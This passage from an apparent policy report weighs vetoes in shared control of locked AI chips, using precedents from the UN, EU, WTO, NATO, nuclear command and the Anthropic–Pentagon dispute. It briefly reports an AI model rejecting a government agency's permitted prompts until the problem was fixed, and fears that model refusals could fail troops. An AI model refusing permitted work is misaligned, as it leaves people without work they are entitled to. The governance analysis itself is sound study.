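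Voluntary promises have had a similar weakness. A French and Mexican proposal, supported by 107 states, asks the permanent members not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. A code of conduct with a similar aim has 130 supporters. Among the permanent members, only France supports the proposal and only France and Britain support the code, and both countries had already stopped casting vetoes.

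The UN Charter requires a Security Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain from voting on resolutions about settling it peacefully. Security Council Report counts eight occasions between 1946 and 1951 when members complied, and cites a scholar who found 16 between 1952 and 1990 when they did not. Members have complied very rarely since 1960. Chips could enforce a similar rule by ignoring the signature of any keyholder with a stake in the decision, but someone would have to decide which keyholders had a stake, and that person could use this power to remove an inconvenient veto.

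Abolishing the veto would take an amendment to the Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

### Hungary and the European Union

EU foreign policy decisions generally need the support of all 27 member states. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, repeatedly withheld Hungary's support. He usually held out for weeks or months, and what he got for giving way varied a great deal.

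In May 2022 Hungary held up an EU embargo on Russian oil for about a month, until the other members exempted oil delivered by pipeline, on which Hungary depended. At a summit in December 2023 its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, blocked €50 billion in aid to Ukraine, then accepted it seven weeks later in return for very little. At the same summit he left the room so that the other 26 leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine. The day before the summit, the European Commission had released about €10 billion it had withheld from Hungary over the independence of its courts. The Commission said Hungary had made the required reforms. Many members of the European Parliament thought the Commission had paid for Orbán's consent, and the Parliament took the Commission to court.

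EU sanctions lapsed unless every member agreed to renew them, usually every six months, so Hungary had regular chances to ask for concessions. In March 2025, for example, the EU removed a few people from its sanctions list to get Hungary's agreement. Expiring chip licenses have the same drawback, since an objector can ask for something at each renewal.

The other members gradually found ways to rely less on Hungary's consent. In December 2025 they agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion, financed by EU bonds, and let Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia opt out of paying the interest. They also used the EU's emergency clause to freeze Russian assets indefinitely, so the freeze no longer needed a vote every six months. Gros (2025), in *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto*, estimates that the opt-out saved the three governments about €80 million a year in total, while they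 received about €9 billion a year from the EU budget. He thinks the other members will remember this when they negotiate the next budget, and that the three governments gave way because they had too much to lose by obstructing.

Gros's title was premature, because Hungary went on blocking the next stage of Ukraine's membership talks, which cover EU law in six groups of topics called clusters. The talks had formally opened in June 2024, but the first cluster had still not been opened when Orbán lost the election of April 2026. Schwartz (2026), in *Hungary drops veto of Ukraine’s EU membership*, reported the change in early June, and the EU scheduled the opening of the first cluster for June 15. That month Hungary was also lifting its veto on €6.6 billion from a fund for arming Ukraine, and the EU was debating how to use the money, according to an AFP report carried by Arab News. Hungary had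 been holding up money from the fund since 2023.

The new government under Péter Magyar gave up the veto in stages. Jarábik (2026) writes in *Friends on Ukraine’s Terms?* that it first secured recognition of its concerns about the rights of the Hungarian minority in Ukraine. Two more accession clusters opened in October (Euronews, *EU opens two more Ukraine accession clusters as Hungary lifts veto*, 2026), but Hungary was not ready to let the rest go ahead until late November (Euronews, *Hungary to drop veto on opening full EU talks with Ukraine*, 2026). An election changed Hungary's policy within two months, after years of pressure from the other members had achieved much less, but even the friendlier government found the veto useful.

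At the start of September 2026, eleven members (Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden) wrote to Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, to seek limits on foreign policy vetoes. In the letter, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*, they warned that without common action the EU would have "legitimacy but no strength". They asked members to stop linking foreign policy decisions to unrelated disputes and to make more use of "constructive abstention", which lets a government stand aside from a decision without blocking it. They also wanted to examine treaty provisions that allow a switch to qualified majority voting, which normally requires 55% of member states representing 65% of the population.

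The switch can't apply to military or defense decisions, and it requires unanimity, so any one of the 16 governments that didn't sign could block it. Like the five permanent members of the Security Council, EU governments can veto the removal of their own vetoes. Designers of a chip scheme who planned to start with unanimity and relax it later would face the same obstacle.

Some of the 16 have good reason to hesitate. The analyst Jan Muś argues in EUalive's *CFSP* that unanimity gives small states an unusually strong formal protection. Without it, they would have to build coalitions, shape the agenda and trade favors, which is easier for large, rich states because they have more diplomats and more to offer. Muś still favors more flexible voting, but expects it to make these differences in influence matter more.

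### Appeal judges at the World Trade Organization

The WTO removed the losing country's veto over trade rulings but kept the consensus rule for appointing appeal judges. The Appellate Body had seven judges with four-year terms, and three of them heard each case. In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge, and from 2017 it refused to let the selection of new judges begin. It complained that the judges had exceeded their powers, missed their 90-day deadline and treated their earlier rulings as binding precedent. Two terms ended in December 2019, which left one judge, and the body has been unable to hear new appeals since.

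American administrations of both parties kept blocking the appointment of judges. By the end of 2024, a group that had grown to 130 of the WTO's 166 members had proposed starting the selection process 82 times, and the United States had objected every time. Some trade lawyers argued that members could appoint judges by majority vote if consensus failed, but the members never tried it. Many members valued the consensus rule for other decisions and didn't want to set a precedent that others could use against them.

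The United States got rid of a court that often ruled against it, though it did not get the reforms it had asked for. A country that loses a case can now appeal to a body with no judges, and the ruling then has no legal force because the appeal never ends. The United States did this in January 2023, after WTO panels ruled against its steel and aluminum tariffs, and India and Indonesia have done it too. The blockage therefore restored the old veto for any losing country, even one that had joined the proposals to fill the vacancies.

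In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others created a substitute for the WTO's appeals process under an existing WTO article on arbitration. Members promise that if one of them appeals in a dispute with another, three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten will hear the appeal and both sides will accept the result. By mid-2025 the arrangement covered 57 WTO members, counting each EU country separately, but had produced only two awards. The first came in December 2022, in a dispute over Colombian duties on frozen fries. There may be so few because members settle more of their disputes. The arrangement can't help in a case against the United States or India, because neither has joined.

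### Sweden's application to NATO

NATO can admit a country only if every existing member agrees and ratifies the decision. Sweden and Finland applied together on May 18, 2022, and Turkey objected at once. It accused both countries, especially Sweden, of sheltering members of the PKK, a Kurdish militant group. It also wanted both countries to end restrictions on arms sales.

In June 2022 the three countries signed a memorandum in which the applicants promised to address these complaints. Sweden then resumed arms exports to Turkey, amended its constitution and made it a crime to take part in a terrorist organization. Turkey also wanted Sweden to extradite people, but the Swedish government could not simply promise that. In December 2022 Sweden's supreme court blocked the extradition of a journalist whom Turkey's president had asked for by name.

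Turkey approved Finland's NATO membership in March 2023 but kept Sweden waiting until January 2024. Three days after the Turkish parliament voted to admit Sweden, the American government approved a $23 billion sale of F-16 fighter jets that Turkey had been seeking since 2021. Sweden had no say over the sale. Turkey had used its veto over Sweden's membership to get the jets from the United States, which wanted Sweden to join.

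Hungary was then the last member left to ratify. It never made a clear demand, though its politicians complained about Swedish criticism of Hungarian democracy. Its parliament approved Sweden's membership on February 26, 2024, three days after Sweden's prime minister visited Budapest and announced the sale of four Swedish fighter jets to Hungary. Sweden joined NATO on March 7, nearly 22 months after applying and 11 months after Finland.

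The delay did less harm than it might have. Britain had promised in May 2022 to help Sweden if anyone attacked it, other allies gave similar assurances, and Sweden attended NATO meetings as an invited country. NATO's members could give Sweden some of the protection of membership without a unanimous vote because their armed forces remained under national control.

### Does removing vetoes speed up decisions?

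Four famous disputes can't show how often vetoes cause problems, because people rarely write about decisions that passed without argument. The EU is the best place to look for a general effect, because its members have moved many subjects from unanimity to majority voting while its institutions otherwise stayed broadly similar.

Heiner Schulz and Thomas König, in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union* (2000), studied how long more than 5,000 legislative proposals took between 1984 and 1995. They used survival analysis, which can include proposals still undecided when the data end. Proposals passed faster under majority voting and more slowly when the European Parliament had a larger role.

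In the usual history of these reforms, informal vetoes paralyzed Europe until a treaty reform in 1987 revived majority voting. Jonathan Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (1999) found that the earlier period had been much more productive than this suggests. His *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-Making* (2007) also concluded that majority voting speeds up legislation, but he and König later disagreed about data and methods, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

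*Decision-Making in International Organizations* (2022), by Thomas Sommerer, Theresa Squatrito, Jonas Tallberg and Magnus Lundgren, compares 30 organizations from 1980 to 2011 and measures performance by how fast their yearly output of decisions grew. It examines majority voting, how much authority members had delegated to permanent staff and other bodies, and access for outside groups such as charities and business associations. These features mattered mostly in combination. For example, access for outside groups went with higher output in organizations that relied more on majority voting. Changing the voting threshold alone may therefore achieve less than the simple models of five keyholders suggest.

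All these studies are hard to interpret because governments choose the voting rules. Daniel Blake and Autumn Lockwood Payton, who collected the rules of 266 intergovernmental organizations for *Balancing Design Objectives* (2015), treat the choice as a compromise between keeping control and letting the organization act. If governments insist on unanimity for the most sensitive subjects, decisions on those subjects would probably be slow under any rule, and comparing them with decisions made by majority vote would overstate the delay caused by the veto. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not remove it.

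The studies also measure only liveness, by counting decisions or the days they took. By these measures, a harmful decision that a veto prevented is a failure. Stopping such decisions is the main reason for having several keyholders for AI compute, but there is no comparable count of disasters that a veto averted.

### Why governments agree to be blocked

Vetoes are common despite all this, and the economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli offered an explanation in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006). Sovereign states can refuse to obey a vote they lose, whereas most models of voting assume that losers must obey. An international organization's voting rule therefore works only if the members that lose a vote find it worthwhile to go along with the result.

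In Maggi and Morelli's model, countries repeatedly vote on whether to take a joint action, and each then decides whether to do its part. Suppose a country would lose 10 by taking part in an action it opposes and would gain 2 a year from continued cooperation, starting next year. If it values each year at 90% of the year before, future cooperation is worth 2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 18, so it complies. At 80%, future cooperation is worth only 8, so it refuses. A unanimity rule avoids such refusals because the organization never acts against a member's wishes.

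In the basic model, the best rule is always either unanimity or the majority rule that members would choose if everyone had to obey. An intermediate threshold doesn't help, because an outvoted country loses the same 10 whatever the margin, and the organization is worth less to it under a less efficient rule. So if members won't comply under the best majority rule, they won't comply under a stricter one that can still outvote them.

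The Iran snapback fits this reasoning. Russia and China had voted for the original sanctions before the nuclear deal, but they refused to recognize the sanctions when the snapback restored them over their objections.

Chips that check signatures would remove Maggi and Morelli's reason for unanimity once they were installed, because an outvoted state couldn't keep its chips running by ignoring the result. But governments could still stay out of the scheme, and binding enforcement makes joining more dangerous. A UN member can defy a resolution if it accepts the consequences, but a state that installs locked chips gives up that option, so it has more reason to demand a veto before installing them. The major powers in 1945 would not accept a duty to act on decisions they had not agreed to, and their successors would probably refuse to let such decisions control their most valuable computers.

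Defenders of consensus also point out that governments rarely cast vetoes. Britain and France haven't used theirs in more than 35 years, and most EU decisions on foreign policy pass without a public dispute. A veto holder that knows it can't be outvoted can negotiate calmly, and the others have a reason to take its concerns into account early. This is a real benefit, but the rarity of vetoes is poor evidence of it. The Hormuz resolution had lost most of its content before anyone voted, and if Russia and China had then abstained, the record would have shown no veto.

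### When a veto stops the machine itself

These four organizations differ most from multi-party control of AI compute in what members can do after a veto. The veto blocks a joint decision, but members keep their own soldiers, money and courts. Those that want to act together can usually do so outside the organization, though with some extra difficulty. In 1999 NATO countries expected Russia and perhaps China to veto Security Council authorization for bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo, so they bombed without it. Keyholders can't start a run on locked chips without the refusing party's signature, because the chips stay disabled until they have it.

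| Refusal | What willing members did instead | What the same step would require with locked chips |
|---|---|---|
| Expected vetoes over Kosovo, 1999 | Used their own aircraft | Enough chips outside the scheme |
| Hungarian opposition to aid for Ukraine, 2025 | Exempted three members from the cost | A rule that lets a keyholder stand aside |
| American refusal to appoint WTO judges | Set up a separate appeal system | Chips that accept a new group of keyholders |
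| Turkish and Hungarian delay over Sweden | Gave their own promises of protection | Help from someone whose chips are already running |

This difference should let a keyholder demand more for its consent. The three governments that opted out of the Ukraine loan would have contributed about €80 million a year towards the interest, so the other members had no reason to offer them much more than that to take part. (The three could still have blocked the use of the EU budget to pay the interest, which would have been more expensive to get around.) But an operator with no other chips could lose the whole value of its run, and a keyholder could ask for a large part of that value. The concessions that Hungary and Turkey obtained therefore probably understate what a keyholder could demand.

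The same difference makes a veto over chips better at preventing misuse. Russia's veto in the Security Council did not stop NATO in 1999, and American and British opposition there did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A permanent member can block the Council's approval of a war but not the war itself. A keyholder that refuses to sign would prevent the run, as long as the operator has no other chips. The Security Council's failures are therefore weak evidence against shared control of compute, though they are good evidence that rivals obstruct each other.

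How far a willing group could work around a refusal depends on how much hardware the scheme covers. If unlocked chips remain on sale, the group could build a new data center, which takes about four months at the fastest pace so far. If every advanced chip has a lock, the group would have to break the locks or make its own chips, and a new chip factory takes years. A scheme with many gaps would therefore resemble the UN more closely, with frequent workarounds and modest concessions in exchange for consent. A complete scheme would make each veto far more powerful, which could do both good and harm.

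Designers could build one of the workarounds, the rule on abstentions, into the chips. A keyholder with doubts could sign a message that it was standing aside, and the chips would then need signatures only from the rest. But if four of five keyholders stood aside, a single signature would start the run. The Security Council avoids this by requiring nine votes in favor no matter how many members abstain. A chip scheme with a similar minimum, such as three signatures out of five, would work like the mix of majority rule and veto that Bouton and colleagues tested. A keyholder that only wanted to avoid responsibility for a run would no longer have to block it, but one that wanted payment would have no reason to stand aside.

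## Can keyholders with vetoes respond to a crisis in time?

Keyholders can respond in time to emergencies they have foreseen if they consent in advance. In other emergencies, a group whose members hold vetoes will often be too slow. Sweden waited nearly 22 months to join NATO, but it came to little harm because other countries promised to protect it in the meantime. An operator that needs locked chips to stop a cyberattack may have only a few hours, and it has no substitute for those chips unless someone else's are already running. Nobody has timed real keyholders, so the evidence comes from a worked example, peacekeeping, nuclear weapons and a quarrel over a software contract.

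### Fifty hours of approvals

Suppose attackers are breaking into hospital computers through an unknown flaw in the software that holds patients' records. A security company wants to run an existing AI model on 2,000 locked chips to find the flaw and write a patch, but four of five keyholders must sign first.

The company has to reach the keyholders. If five keyholders each take six hours on average to answer, with the same chance of answering in each hour until they do, the third answer arrives after 4.7 hours on average, the fourth after 7.7 and the fifth after 13.7. Requiring all five answers instead of four would therefore nearly double the wait, even if nobody objected. Duty officers who answered within an hour on average would cut the wait for the fourth answer to 77 minutes. But an officer with no power to decide can only pass the message on, and the attack might disrupt the network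 that carries it.

To judge the request, the keyholders also need to know which model the company plans to run, whose software it will search and who will see the results, because a description of an unpatched flaw also shows attackers how to break into hospital computers. Then they have to deliberate, and if two of them refuse, the company must negotiate or change its plan. The durations in this table are invented, but none is extreme.

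| Step | Consent requested during the attack | Consent given in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching four keyholders | 8 hours | None |
| Giving them enough information | 6 hours | 1 hour to check that the request fits the permit |
| Deliberation | 24 hours | None |
| Overcoming a refusal | 12 hours | None |
| Finding the flaw and testing a patch | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Installing the patch in hospitals | 48 hours | 48 hours |
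| Total | 108 hours | 59 hours |

The right-hand column shows the effect of pre-authorization, which is consent given in advance to a defined class of uses. The keyholders might have signed a permit months earlier that let the company run one named model on up to 2,000 chips for up to 72 hours during an attack. This saves 49 hours. If the number of hospitals broken into doubles every 12 hours, it grows 17-fold in that time. The response still takes nearly two and a half days, and the table leaves out the time before anyone notices the attack.

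With pre-authorization, keyholders decide whether to sign a permit before a crisis begins. A keyholder can still refuse or ask for something in return, but it can't exploit the operator's desperation, and it doesn't yet know whom the permit will help. Deciding early matters most if one of the keyholders later turns out to be behind the attack.

The permit also has to be hard to revoke, because if any single keyholder could revoke it at any time, each would have a veto again just when the permit was needed. There still has to be a way to revoke it, or a permit that proved dangerous would stay valid until it expired. Letting any two of the five keyholders revoke it would match the original rule, under which two refusals block a request.

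### Months to send peacekeepers

A day of deliberation is fast by the standards of international organizations. For *Time to React*, the political scientist Heidi Hardt collected data on 61 peace operations between 1991 and 2009 and interviewed 50 ambassadors at the four regional organizations that had authorized them. She measured how long each operation took to start on the ground after the host government or the UN requested it. According to a review of the book in The Global Observatory, the African Union was the fastest, averaging 3.8 months, and the European Union was the slowest, averaging six. The Organization of American States and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe were in between.

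The EU had far more money and soldiers than the African Union, so resources can't explain the order of their response times. Hardt argues that African Union ambassadors knew each other better and settled more of their differences in corridors and over dinner, while EU ambassadors relied on formal meetings. In one of her cases, Serbia threatened to end the OSCE's mission in Kosovo after Kosovo declared independence in 2008. Serbia's ambassador, who had become friends with other women ambassadors at a regular lunch, argued against her own government's position, and the mission survived.

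There are other possible explanations. The reviewer, Michael Snyder, notes that Hardt didn't control for the type of operation, and a few civilian advisers are easier to approve and send than a large armed force. The voting rules differ too. The African Union's 15-member Peace and Security Council can fall back on a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, whereas a single EU government can block a mission. Snyder also questions whether faster is always better, since troops who arrive quickly without enough rifles may achieve little.

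These months don't indicate how long signatures would take, because a keyholder doesn't have to find and transport soldiers. The finding about friendship is more relevant to a chip scheme. Officials who trust each other will probably approve an urgent request sooner, but they are also less independent and may talk each other into approving a bad one.

*Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2024) later tried to measure the separate stages of a response: recognizing the crisis, deciding what to do and doing it. It also takes account of how precise and binding the decision is. It applies this framework to the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Guinea's health ministry notified the World Health Organization (WHO) in March, but the WHO did not declare an international emergency until August. The WHO's director-general makes that declaration after taking advice from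 a committee, and no member state can veto it. Removing vetoes from a chip scheme would therefore not guarantee a quick response, because officials can be slow to recognize an emergency under any voting rule.

### Nuclear weapons: always and never

Nuclear commanders have had to plan for making decisions within minutes. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast can take much less. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) describes what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never" dilemma. The weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, which is a liveness property with a very short deadline, and never launch otherwise, which is a safety property.

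In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), Feaver and Geers add a third requirement: elected civilians should control the weapons much more tightly than ordinary ones. Measures that help with one requirement tend to make another harder to meet.

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the warhead will not arm until someone enters the correct code. The lock guards against use by thieves or a rogue officer. It also makes the weapon less reliable in a crisis, because a crew that has lost contact with whoever holds the code cannot arm it.

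Under a two-person rule, two people must act together at a given step, for example by each entering part of a code. With this two-of-two threshold, one absent or unwilling person can stop a legitimate step. Lewis and Tertrais found that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea, about which little is known, claims to use such a rule somewhere in its chain of command. Armed forces can reduce the risk of a blocked step by training crews to obey and keeping spare crews on duty, but these measures wouldn't work with sovereign governments.

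Advance delegation was the largest concession to "always". In May 1957 President Eisenhower authorized senior commanders to use nuclear weapons without a specific order if an attack left no time to get one. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, published the detailed instructions that followed. They covered a nuclear attack on the United States, missiles launched at it from a submarine, and major attacks on large American forces abroad. A commander's authority lasted only until he could reach the president or a successor. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, from The President and the Bomb, describes an early version from February 1957 that also limited commanders to necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report to the president immediately.

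Eisenhower spent more than a year tightening the wording so that nobody could assume this authority by accident or on false information. But according to Burr, the instructions still generally did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces overseas, so the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war in response to a Soviet invasion with tanks.

Advance delegation weakened civilian control and the assurance that weapons would never be used without authorization. A commander who is cut off from the president must already have everything needed to launch, including any codes. Feaver and Geers conclude that such a commander could also make an unauthorized launch look authorized to subordinates, so the system depends on the commander's integrity. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who headed the bomber force and believed he had this authority, told a presidential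 commission that he would destroy Soviet planes on the ground if he saw them gathering for an attack. That would have been a first strike, well beyond the attacks listed in Eisenhower's instructions.

The scope of this delegation also grew, and documents from 1968 describe a plan for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president had been killed or could not be found. President Johnson's advisers recommended allowing commanders to respond to one country without attacking the other, and requiring a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack. Up to seven commanders held delegated authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, and in 1976 the government reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of it.

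### One chain of command

These locks and rules are a poor model for sharing power. In the United States only the president can legally order a nuclear strike, and the two-person rule divides the physical ability to carry out the order. Lewis and Tertrais say this makes the weapons more likely to fire only on the proper authority's order. The second officer confirms that an order is genuine, whereas a keyholder in an AI scheme would judge whether a proposed use of the compute was a good idea, and might work for a rival state.

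The nearest nuclear precedent for a shared key involved two close allies. From 1959 to 1963, launching the American Thor missiles based in Britain required a British officer's key for the missile and an American officer's key for the warhead. Either government could stop a launch, but both had other nuclear weapons they could use alone. Similarly, Lewis and Tertrais note that NATO's collective use of nuclear weapons requires a consensus of all members, but the United States, Britain and France can each use their own weapons without the others' agreement.

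Eisenhower's government also hid its advance delegation from its allies, even though the weapons might have exploded on or over their territory. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that the instructions would leak and that allies would try to restrict the weapons or expel American forces. Keyholders couldn't hide a permit from each other, since several of them would have to sign it. Agreeing on the permit would therefore take longer, but it would also be harder for one government to stretch the permit's meaning in private.

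Lewis and Tertrais suggest a check weaker than a veto, requiring the American president to consult the vice president, the defense secretary and the top military officer if time allows. They found no evidence that adversaries take a nuclear state less seriously because it decides collectively. For AI compute, a duty to consult would preserve speed and give keyholders a chance to object, but it wouldn't stop an operator determined to go ahead.

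### What a permit could safely cover

American presidents were most willing to delegate authority to use nuclear weapons for defense. Documents obtained by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that the presidents accepted almost automatic use against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use in other circumstances. Feaver and Geers explain that defense was the easier case because an air-defense missile is useful for only a short time, and firing one by mistake over North America is less likely to start a war than firing one at the Soviet Union.

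They make the same distinction for cyberattacks, which can do damage before a human can respond. Defenders can often isolate and remove malicious code without knowing who sent it, and system administrators already have the authority to do so on their own networks. Retaliation requires identifying the attacker, which can take months and may never succeed. Some cases fall in between. In 2011 the US government took over a network of hijacked computers called Coreflood, but it had to notify the computers' owners and get their permission before removing the malware.

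A keyholders' permit could follow this division. It might cover searching for flaws, and writing patches, in software that belongs to the operator or its customers. The operator would still need signatures at the time to take over other people's machines or train a new model, even if it called the purpose defensive.

Chips could enforce part of such a permit better than Eisenhower could enforce his instructions. A guarantee processor might check the model's digital fingerprint, count the chips and stop the run after 72 hours, so keyholders would not have to trust the operator to obey those limits. But it could not detect the operator's purpose, because searching the hospitals' software for a flaw takes the same computation whether the operator means to fix the flaw or exploit it. Keyholders would have to judge that from who held the permit, who received the results and what auditors found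 afterwards. Punishing misuse after an audit would not undo it, so the permit should cover only uses whose abuse the keyholders could tolerate.

Pre-authorization also works only for foreseen emergencies. Feaver and Geers note that it is hard to decide in advance what to do in a situation you can barely imagine. A narrow permit may not cover the real crisis, and one broad enough to cover any crisis would let the operator use the chips almost freely. Many designers would therefore add an emergency override, which lets someone act without the usual consent but has its own dangers.

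### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the United States had a public dispute over whether a company could refuse certain military uses of its AI. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to American defense and intelligence agencies since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in mass surveillance.

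This limit was contractual and involved no shared key. Judge Rita Lin found in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The company couldn't see what the department typed into Claude, so it might never have known if the department had broken the agreement. It also couldn't change a model or shut it down after delivery.

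The Pentagon and Anthropic nevertheless argued about whether the military would need the company's approval during an attack. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that in early December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company offered an exception for missile defense. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a defense official gave a similar account of a nuclear missile scenario, summing up Amodei's answer as "You could call us".

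In the first account, Anthropic wanted to approve the use while the missiles were in the air, while in the second it was willing to authorize a class of uses in advance. Both could be true if Amodei suggested a call and the company offered the exception afterwards. Only the exception would be practical with less than half an hour to respond, because even a supplier that wanted to agree would have to answer the phone and understand what it was approving.

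Michael's other worry was that the software might fail in combat. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir, a defense software company, whether the forces had used Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael told a podcast he imagined a guardrail or a refusal leaving troops at risk in the next fight. Anthropic called its question routine, and Amodei later confirmed to the department that he had no objection to the use.

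A model can refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The Defense Department tested each new model before using it. Such testing can reveal a model's refusals, but it can't show whether a human keyholder will sign.

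On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department, and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of its products. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, though some had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

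Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it and had given the company no proper chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier, as MeriTalk notes.

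On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted 2–1 to uphold the parallel designation. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that openly enforcing a contract's restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

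On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as still open in mid-November. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Michael has insisted the company remains a designated risk despite a federal judge's ruling. No later ruling has been reported, so as of early December 2026 one designation stands and a court has struck down the other.

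Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the military of AI in a crisis. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) reports that American forces relied heavily on Claude to choose targets when they attacked Iran, and Anthropic could not have stopped them. The Pentagon meanwhile turned to OpenAI and Google. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September and expected to finish that month. Replacing a supplier that held no key therefore took about seven months. If every advanced chip needed a keyholder's signature, a new supplier would need the same signature.

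A refusal takes effect much faster when users don't have their own copy of the model. Constantin writes that in June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India, who were presumably using them over the internet, lost access overnight. Locked chips would put operators in a similar position, even if the machines were in their own buildings.

The dispute is better evidence about which schemes governments would join than about how keyholders would behave. The Pentagon objected to a supplier's veto even though the supplier had no way to enforce it. In June a presidential memo barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or changing a model that American forces depend on unless the government approves. A government that objects to an American company's veto would hardly let China or even an ally hold a key to its military computers. It might accept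 such keys on civilian chips if its rivals did too, but it would probably demand an exemption for its armed forces, whose use of AI other governments have most reason to fear.

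## Why does an emergency override reopen the path to unilateral use?

An emergency override would let someone start locked chips in a crisis that nobody foresaw when writing the permits. But anyone who wants to misuse the chips could also use the override if it is easier than meeting the normal rule. The scheme is therefore no safer than its override, however many signatures the normal rule requires. The evidence consists of three cases in which a political body found a way around its own veto, and an argument with invented numbers.

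### Two routes to the same chips

Suppose four of five keyholders must normally sign. With the 10% failure rates used earlier, a misuse has a 0.046% chance of passing. Now add one official who can declare an emergency and start any run alone. Assume this official is more reliable than the keyholders, with only a 5% chance of allowing any given misuse. The misuse goes ahead if either route lets it through:

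P(misuse passes) = 1 − (1 − 0.00046) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.0504

The risk is now about 5%, some 110 times higher than before, and nearly all of it comes from the official. Even requiring all five keyholders to sign under the normal rule would reduce the risk only from 5.04% to 5.00%.

If two officials must both agree, and each independently has a 5% chance of allowing the misuse, the override adds 0.25 percentage points to the risk, bringing the total to about 0.3%. This assumes the second official can refuse. If the first official can dismiss the second, the risk may be close to 5% again.

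An override also has benefits, which the next table includes under the assumption that the officials wrongly refuse legitimate requests as often as they wrongly allow misuses.

| Rule | Chance a misuse passes | Chance a legitimate request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5, no override | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 4 of 5, or one official (5% failure rate) | 5.0% | 0.41% |
| 4 of 5, or two officials together (5% each) | 0.30% | 0.79% |
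| 4 of 5, or two officials together (10% each) | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 3 of 5, no override | 0.86% | 0.86% |

An override held by two very reliable officials does slightly better than lowering the threshold to three of five, with fewer misuses and fewer blocked requests. But if the officials are only as reliable as the keyholders, the lower threshold is better on both counts. This kind of override therefore makes sense only if its designers can find people they trust more than the keyholders, and in that case they might have made those people keyholders instead.

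Overrides are usually meant to save time, but how fast they are depends on how many people must agree. If four of the five keyholders have to declare the emergency, the fourth answer still takes 7.7 hours on average, as it did for the hospital request. If any two can declare it, the average wait falls to 2.7 hours, but two bad keyholders are then enough for a misuse, so the risk of misuse rises from 0.046% to 8.1%.

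Four keyholders might still save time, because deciding whether there is an attack can be easier than deciding whether a run is safe. But if confirming an attack unlocks the chips for any run, nobody has checked the run itself, which was the purpose of requiring their signatures.

### Weaker powers and checkable triggers

The argument assumes that the override gives access to the same power as the keyholders' approval. An override that unlocked only a few chips, or only models the keyholders had already approved, would do less harm in the wrong hands. Suppose misuse of the full system would cause 1,000 units of harm. If a request for such misuse has a 0.046% chance of passing, the expected harm is 0.46. Giving one official full emergency powers raises it to about 50. If limited powers kept the official from causing more than 10 units of harm, the override would add only 0.5.

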